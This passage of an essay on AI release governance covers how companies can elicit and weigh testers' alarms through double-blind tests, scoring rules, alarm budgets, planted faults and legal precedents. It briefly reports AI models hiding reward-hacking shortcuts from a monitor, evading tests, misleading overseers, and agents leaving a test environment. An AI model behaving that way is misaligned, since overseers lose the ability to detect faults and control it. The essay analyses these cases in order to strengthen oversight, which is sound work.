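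The information did affect how long the amateurs searched. Those who knew that one area was empty spent 69 seconds less on the third area than those who didn't. The difference for professionals was only seven seconds and could easily be chance. The amateurs' shorter search is the more relevant result for an AI tester whose managers hope for a clean report. Lit's handlers expected to find something, whereas a tester before a launch hears that the model is nearly ready. She may stop looking a little sooner without ever deciding to hide a concern.

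Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, argue that the experiment does not discredit dogs' alerts in general. But if a handler passes his suspicion to his dog, they argue, the dog's alert does not independently support it. Similarly, if a tester objects to a model knowing that the head of safety distrusts it, the company may count the head of safety's doubt twice.

### Keeping expectations away from overseers

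In *Florida v. Harris*, the US Supreme Court accepted controlled tests as evidence of a dog's reliability, so it matters who knows where the scent is during a test. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* explains that an evaluator who knows the location can reveal it to both the dog and the handler. In a *double-blind* test, nobody present knows the location.

Canine detection teams can do much worse in tests when the evaluator does not know the answers. Behaviorist Book Club's *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing* reprints the results of Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026), who analysed six years of certification tests by 133 teams. Teams passed 94% of vehicle searches and 100% of luggage searches when the evaluator knew the answers, but 72% and 88% in double-blind tests. Behaviorist Book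 Club concludes that handlers had been reading the evaluators' cues, but the published summary does not establish this. Many teams that failed passed on a second attempt, which suggests that some only needed practice. DeChant and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of test, but their evaluator was a researcher who knew about unintentional cues.

An AI company can copy the double-blind test with fairly little effort. Someone outside the launch team gives the tester a version without saying whether it is the launch candidate, an older release or a copy with a planted fault. The person who collects the tester's estimate should not know either, and the tester should not learn the launch date until she has entered it. This works less well for a major new model, because she will recognise it at once. It also doesn't help when a tester deliberately withholds her view.

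### Rewarding honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that people get the best average result by reporting the probability they really believe. The best known is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a tester believes that a version has a 30% chance of a serious fault.

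| Probability she reports | Score if there is a fault | Score if there is none | Average she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Honest reporting gives her the lowest average score. In general, if she believes *p* and reports *f*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², so a false report worsens it by the square of the distortion. A simpler rule that scored her on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would not work. If she believed the probability of a fault was 30%, she would do best by reporting 0%, so the rule would reward testers for keeping quiet about every fault they thought less likely than not.

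The Brier score penalizes small distortions only lightly. A tester who believes 17% but reports 5%, just below the threshold for a hold, worsens her expected score by only 0.014. If her manager's approval matters more to her than that, she will report the lower number. An infiltrator will accept the worst possible score on one release. The company can increase the reward for good scores, but it can hardly match what a rival might pay or what the tester's own shares might gain from a successful launch.

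The company also has to learn whether a tester's forecast was right, and it may never find out if it retrains a halted model. It should therefore base the reward on planted faults and on releases that reviewers have searched thoroughly. It should pay each tester for her own average score instead of rewarding only the best tester, because a prize for the winner encourages testers to gamble on extreme forecasts.

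### Limiting the number of alarms

Another remedy is to limit how many alarms each overseer can raise. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, studied group decisions that depend on preferences only the members know. Suppose a committee member can describe her preference on any proposal as strong or weak. On a single proposal, she loses nothing by claiming that it is strong. But if the committee faces 100 unrelated proposals, knows that members typically feel strongly about 30, and lets her say "strong" exactly 30 times, each exaggeration uses up a claim that she will want for a proposal she cares about more. Her best plan is then to be as truthful as the limit allows.

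Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the loss from members' incentives to misreport becomes negligible as the number of independent decisions grows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness, but the share of lies still shrinks towards zero.

The theorem applies only partly to alarms, because it concerns what people want, not what they know. A tester who hates one product may want to stop it more than anything else, so an alarm budget gives her no reason to hold back. The budget does limit the damage. In the earlier example, if she can trigger three five-day holds in 100 releases, she can cost the company at most $3 million.

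A limit on alarms can also leave an honest tester with none when a faulty release arrives. The tester in the running example objects to an average of 2.4 releases in 100. With a budget of three alarms, she would run out too early in about 22% of 100-release periods, and with a budget of five, in about 3%. These figures assume that alarms are independent, but a flawed training method could make several releases faulty in a row. A cautious tester might also save her last alarm for something worse and say nothing about a real fault.

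The company should therefore limit how many holds a tester can trigger alone, but never how many concerns she can report. After she uses up her holds, each further alarm should still get an independent review and can still lead to a hold if a second overseer independently objects.

### Comparing overseers with each other

*Peer prediction* scores people when nobody knows the right answer. It relies on the idea that an honest, informative answer helps to predict what other people will answer, as *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) explains. The method comes from crowdsourcing, and the paper applies it to evaluating language models.

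Suppose two testers each catch 60% of planted faults and object to 10% of sound versions, in a set where a third of the versions are faulty. The second tester has a 47.5% chance of objecting if the first objects, and a 19% chance if she doesn't. The company asks the first tester only whether she has a concern, uses the corresponding percentage as her forecast that her colleague will object, and gives her the Brier score for it. If she answers honestly, the forecast matches what she should expect, so a lie in either direction worsens her average score by 0.08.

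Scoring testers against a colleague's answers works only if the colleague is honest. If both testers always report no concern, each scores about 0.04, much better than the average of 0.18 for two honest testers (lower is better). The method could therefore reward testers for suppressing their concerns. Some versions avoid this by comparing how often testers agree about the same release with how often their answers match across different releases, so that always reporting no concern earns nothing.

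Peer prediction is also weakest on real releases, where a company needs it most because, unlike with planted faults, it doesn't already know the answers. If 1% of releases are faulty and testers catch 40% of those, one tester's alarm raises the chance of another's only from 2% to 8%, and a lie lowers a tester's expected score by just 0.004. A tester who notices something she expects her colleagues to miss even has a reason not to report it, because staying quiet would better predict their answers. Companies should therefore use peer prediction to find testers whose answers look careless or coordinated, and never to penalise a lone alarm.

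### Random tests and separate reporting lines

Planted faults can reveal that a tester has stopped objecting, but only if she can't tell when she is being tested. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, rolls dice to decide where to hide drugs in his certification tests, according to WSIU. Sometimes there is nothing to find in several searches in a row, and he says some new teams failed because they couldn't believe that. An AI company should likewise choose at random when to plant a fault, because testers will learn to object once per batch if every batch contains one.

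A dishonest tester can still report every planted fault honestly and lie only about the product she wants to stop. The company can check for this by giving her disguised and undisguised versions of that product. If she objects to 8 of 40 sound versions when she knows which team made them and to 1 of 40 when she doesn't, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. However, she may recognize the disguised versions, and few companies could run 80 tests to check one suspicion.

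The company can also use planted faults to check whether managers pass alarms on. It can have a tester report a planted fault without telling the managers above her that it is a test, then see whether her estimate reaches the decision-maker unchanged. Sending every estimate directly to the decision-maker, with a copy to someone outside the launch team, is even safer.

People whom the company rewards for launching on time should not decide an overseer's pay and promotion. OpenAI did the opposite with its Model Behavior team when it moved the testers into the group that improves its models. However, testers who work far from the developers may learn less about the product. Separation also leaves other pressures in place. Everyone with shares may gain from a launch, an outside testing firm may want another contract, and Milliken's interviewees often kept quiet to protect relationships with colleagues,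 which would remain after a reorganisation.

### Protecting a monitor's score

Developers can make a monitor model's score less informative by training the watched model to lower it. The watched model may learn to commit fewer faults, or to commit the same faults in a form the monitor misses. Both lower the score equally, so the training favours whichever change is easier. Suppose a monitor used to flag 90 of 100 faulty outputs in a fixed set of tasks and now flags 10. The model may be producing only 11 faulty outputs, or it may still be producing 100, with the monitor catching only 10% of them. When Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the effect was of the second kind, as the model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts while signs of cheating in its work increased.

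Developers can cause a milder version of the problem without any training if they produce many candidate models and choose the one with the lowest monitor score. They should keep at least one monitor that they never use for training or selecting models, and measure every monitor's hit rate again on fresh planted faults after the model changes. They can still learn from a flag by finding what caused the fault and correcting the training data or the reward. But if they keep revising the model until the reserved monitor raises no flags, that monitor will also gradually become less informative. A monitored system might also influence its monitor, so developers should regularly check the monitor with tests that don't involve that system.

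The team that owns a monitor should not be able to change its cut-off just before a launch. In the earlier example, a new version raised daily flags from 5,090 to 6,000. A slightly stricter cut-off would bring the number back to normal without changing the product, and an engineer under pressure could sincerely believe the old setting was too sensitive. The stricter cut-off would also miss more faults, as happened when Alfano and colleagues tightened theirs.

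Banning all changes to the cut-off would not work either, because an update to the watched model can shift every score and make the old cut-off meaningless. Well before the launch, the company should write down how the cut-off will be reset, for example by choosing the value at which the monitor flags 1% of a stored set of harmless prompts. Someone outside the launch team should do the reset and report the number of flags at the old and new cut-offs.

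Even a reset done in good faith can hide a fault. If the new version flatters users in ordinary conversations, its scores may rise on the harmless prompts too, and the flattery will become part of the new baseline. A reviewer should read a sample of the new version's answers to those prompts before anyone accepts the new cut-off.

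## Deciding who answers for halts and for overruled alarms

Suppose a manager holds a launch because of a tester's alarm and engineers find nothing, or she overrules the tester and users discover a serious fault a month later. People will ask who was to blame, and often nobody was. In the running example, five out of six of the tester's alarms are false, and about one in 20 releases launched at a 5% chance of a fault will be faulty. A halting rule should therefore state in advance what each person answers for.

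### Three responsibilities

The overseer answers for raising the alarm in good faith. She must have examined what she says she examined and must report the probability she believes, but she does not have to be right in any one case. The decision-maker answers for the choice to halt or overrule, and for applying the organisation's thresholds in making it. The organisation answers for testing the overseer, measuring how many faults its reviewers can find, and setting the thresholds before anyone has a launch date to protect.

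Suppose the company launches after a search that found nothing, and the release turns out to be faulty. If the tester marked sessions she had never read, she is at fault. If the manager launched at a 9% chance of a fault when the threshold was 6%, the manager is at fault. If the company assumed without checking that its reviewers find 80% of faults, and they find only 10%, the company itself is at fault. If none of this happened, the company took a reasonable risk and was unlucky.

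A critic can object that this division lets everyone escape blame. The tester can't say what was wrong, the manager says she trusted the tester, and the company says it tested the tester properly. If the manager halts a launch because of the tester's feeling, others have no stated reason to refute, whereas they could challenge a halt based on a failed security test by showing that the test was flawed.

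The manager has to defend her decision to rely on the tester's feeling, not the feeling itself. She can cite facts that others can check, such as the tester's record on similar faults, what the tester examined and what the halt would cost. A board member can then ask whether the record covers this kind of model, or whether the manager applied the same threshold last time. If the answers are poor, the manager made a bad decision even if engineers later find a fault. This is a form of warranted deference, in which the manager relies on the tester's record instead of her own understanding.

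If the company has no record of how the tester's past alarms turned out, a manager who orders a long halt can offer only her personal confidence in the tester, although she can still justify a cheap review. Even a good record shows a customer who loses the service only that the alarm was worth heeding. She still doesn't know what might be wrong with the product, so she cannot show that her own use of it was safe.

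### Advice from people who cannot show their data

Sponsors of clinical trials, usually drug companies, have to decide whether to stop a trial based on advice they can only partly check. The advice comes from a *data monitoring committee*, a group of independent experts who examine the results while the trial is still running. The committee can compare patients who received the new treatment with those who did not, but the sponsor generally cannot, because knowing the interim results might bias how it runs the trial.

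Under the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the committee can recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, or suspending enrolment until an uncertainty is resolved, but the sponsor makes the final decision. When the committee recommends a change, it should explain its reasons as clearly as possible and share only the minimum data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision. The committee usually needs less proof to recommend stopping for harm than for benefit.

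The sponsor can rely on this advice because other safeguards replace full disclosure. A written charter sets out the committee's duties beforehand, and committee members should have no significant financial ties to the sponsor beyond their pay for serving. The committee, or the group that prepares its confidential reports, keeps records of the closed meetings, which the FDA can request after the trial. An AI company could similarly store a tester's original entry and the sessions she marked, so that someone outside the launch team can later examine the decision.

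The comparison is limited because the committee has reasons for its advice and withholds most of the data behind them, whereas a tester with an unexplained alarm has no reasons to give. The trial model shows how a company can separate advice from decisions, but not that advice without reasons is reliable.

The FDA warns that defining independence too narrowly can exclude the most knowledgeable experts. OpenAI faces a similar problem with its outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The less these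 assessors can examine, the less anyone can infer about a model's safety when they raise no alarm.

### Shah v HSBC

English courts have considered what an institution must prove after it stops something on a suspicion it did not explain. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects money comes from crime risks prosecution if it moves the money without first reporting its suspicion and getting consent. It can also commit an offence by telling the customer anything likely to prejudice an investigation.

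In September 2006, Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, asked HSBC's private bank in London to return about $28 million to the Swiss bank it had come from. HSBC refused, telling him only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations". It had reported him to the Serious Organised Crime Agency, and it transferred the money 12 days after blocking it, once the agency had consented. HSBC also held up a payment of $7,282.50 to Shah's former employee, who went to the Zimbabwean police. Zimbabwe's central bank later seized Shah's investments there. He and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million, and by the trial both sides accepted that the money in their accounts was not criminal.

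A judge decided for HSBC without a trial, but the Court of Appeal partly reversed this in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010). The bank had to prove that it had really suspected money laundering, because otherwise any bank could refuse a customer's instructions without court scrutiny. But the bank did not have to show that its suspicion was reasonable. Following an earlier criminal case, the court said that to suspect something, a person must think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of it, and that "a vague feeling of unease would not suffice".

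A second appeal concerned how much the bank had to disclose. According to Clifford Chance's *Suspicious Minds* (2011), HSBC had provided anonymised copies of staff memos and messages, and one judge suggested this was more than the law required. The court held that a bank must disclose enough to establish that it had the necessary suspicion.

At the High Court trial, *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the relevant suspicion was that of Michael Wigley, the officer who decided which reports went to the agency. He gave evidence over six days and named seven factors behind his suspicion, including the size of the transfer and the money's quick return to the same bank. His written report had mentioned only some of them, and he accepted that it was very poorly worded. He also agreed that he would have had one less ground for suspicion if he had spoken to Shah's account manager, who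 had checked Shah's explanation with the Swiss bank. The judge nevertheless found that Wigley had honestly suspected a crime, and HSBC won. The judge also found that the bank's delays had not caused the losses.

HSBC could have made its defence easier by documenting who was responsible. CMS's *Banks' obligations to customers are subject to money laundering reporting requirements* points out that Wigley had no formal responsibility for this part of the HSBC group, which allowed the Shahs to dispute whether the bank itself had suspected anything. Before the first alarm, an AI company should likewise name the person who can halt a release.

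When a tester says only that a model feels off, her manager can have a proper suspicion based on her record, since a 17% chance of a fault is much more than fanciful. This is so even though the tester herself may seem to have only the vague unease that the court ruled out. Wigley similarly took account of a colleague's suspicion because that colleague's team knew the customer. It is less clear whether a monitor model's alarm can be treated the same way. The Court of Appeal left open in theory whether a suspicion generated by a computer would count, but thought it almost impossible that a bank would make a report without any human input. A company can avoid the question by having a named person adopt a monitor's alarm before it leads to a long halt.

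The parallel is limited because the law forced HSBC to stop the payments and restricted what it could explain, whereas an AI company usually chooses to halt and is free to say why. The case also concerned only a customer's claim over a halt, so it gives no guidance on who answers for an overruled alarm. And the courts asked whether the suspicion was honest, not whether such suspicions were usually right. Wigley's office received about 10,000 internal reports a year and passed on about 4,500, and HSBC did not have to show how many of them had led to a criminal. Parliament accepted that innocent customers would sometimes suffer. An AI company that wants its halts to be justified, and not merely lawful, needs a record of how often such alarms have been right.

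### Who can stop a release

At the leading AI companies, senior executives or internal committees decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse the decision, and its safety and security committee can delay a launch. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels.

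These frameworks focus on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and rely mainly on evaluations and expert assessments of dangerous capabilities. None of them requires the company to halt because an overseer feels that something is wrong, though executives can still choose to. OpenAI came closest to committing to such halts when it promised, after the GPT-4o update, to block launches based on qualitative evidence. But a tester who relies on that promise still needs someone with the authority to block a launch.

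Companies revise these frameworks often. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that any frontier training run using reinforcement learning should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said OpenAI was still writing the framework. The framework would be a natural place to state who must answer an alarm during training, when a halt costs less than it would after release.

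### The halts and doubts of autumn 2026

OpenAI published those guidelines on 28 September, the day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Ray, the company had previously called the model state of the art in areas including software engineering, cybersecurity and science. But Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and OpenAI gave those measured results more weight than the model's capabilities.

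OpenAI has also paused work in response to observed behaviour. In July 2026 its agents left a test environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and describes the safeguards it has added since the incident.

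Anthropic's halt in November is harder to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. It was a precaution based on judgement, not a response to a measured fault in a particular model. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, for the more specific reason that it considered its filters against misuse inadequate, and the pause is to last until they improve. Amodei gave reasons for both decisions, so neither was a response to an unexplained alarm, but the training delay shows that a company will accept a substantial halt without first finding a fault.

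The doubts Axios reported the same month were closer to feelings. Axios said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises the report, which drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions. Some interviewees thought people could keep control of much more capable models, while others wanted to pause training.

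The people interviewed explained their doubts by pointing to models that recognise tests and mislead the people overseeing them, and Axios reported that both companies had found their strongest models hard to contain in internal tests. The doubts therefore rested partly on measurements, but the conclusion that the models could not be released safely was a judgement. That judgement is hard to weigh as evidence because anonymous interviews do not show how many employees share it, which model each of them examined or how often they have been right. Both companies could find out by asking staff to estimate privately how likely it is that each model they have worked with has a serious fault.

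### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on stopping an AI system, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as those used to help select job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can decide not to use them, override their outputs or stop them safely with a button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to make sure its overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. If an organisation has reason to think the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

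The Act does not make an overseer justify pressing the stop button. The duty to suspend is less clear, because it depends on having "reason to consider" that there is a risk. An alarm from a tested overseer could plausibly be such a reason, but a newcomer's unease probably could not. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

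Other rules cover the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to the public. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this, and it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to assign responsibility for managing and checking those risks.

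The code requires measurable levels of risk, but developers may compare them with qualitative estimates. Developers must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. A tester's alarm could therefore raise an estimate or widen the margin. It would not by itself oblige a signatory to halt, and a fault like flattery may not count as a systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who raise alarms if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at a company that trains the largest models. The employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a danger to the authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken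 the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several ways listed in the law.

A belief without stated reasons probably does not qualify. The employee need not prove the danger, but someone who can't say what is wrong will struggle to show that the danger is specific. A good track record might help her show reasonable cause, but it would not show what the danger was. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, for which a good-faith belief is enough, but that belief must concern the same kinds of danger or violation. A tester who felt uneasy about a chatbot's manner, as OpenAI's did in 2025, would very likely fall outside both protections, and so would an outside contractor. The company's own rule is therefore the only protection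 for most unexplained alarms.

### Duties a halting rule could impose

The rule should first require a named person to reply in writing to every alarm by a fixed date. The reply can summarise the alarm's entry in the safety case. SB 53 offers a partial model, since it requires large developers to give an employee who uses the anonymous channel monthly updates on the investigation. Replying also counters one motive for silence, the belief that objecting changes nothing. It takes little work, because even five independent testers like the one in the running example would raise only about 120 alarms in 1,000 releases.

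The company should not penalise honest false alarms, since that would mean penalising this tester for most of the alarms she raises. It can still give less weight to alarms from someone with a poor record, or move her to work she does better, as long as it judges her whole record and not one expensive halt. It should reserve penalties for lying, claiming to have examined something she did not, or deliberately withholding a concern. It also should not penalise a manager who halts a launch within the rules and finds nothing, because otherwise she will learn to overrule alarms.

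Someone who took no part in the original decisions should later review both halts and overrulings. Companies tend to investigate launches that went wrong, but they give little attention to overrulings that caused no visible trouble or to faults that a halt prevented. The reviewer should take a random sample of each kind of decision and judge it from the written record before learning how it turned out. Engineers should then search the releases that went ahead despite an alarm for faults as thoroughly as they would search a halted one.

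The review can also show whether decision-makers are too optimistic. Suppose managers overrule 20 alarms and record a 5% chance of a fault each time. If their estimates are right, they should expect about one faulty release. The chance of four or more would be under 2%, assuming the faults are unrelated. If four releases do turn out to be faulty, the company should lower its estimate of how many faults its searches find and reopen any recent overruling that would no longer meet the threshold.
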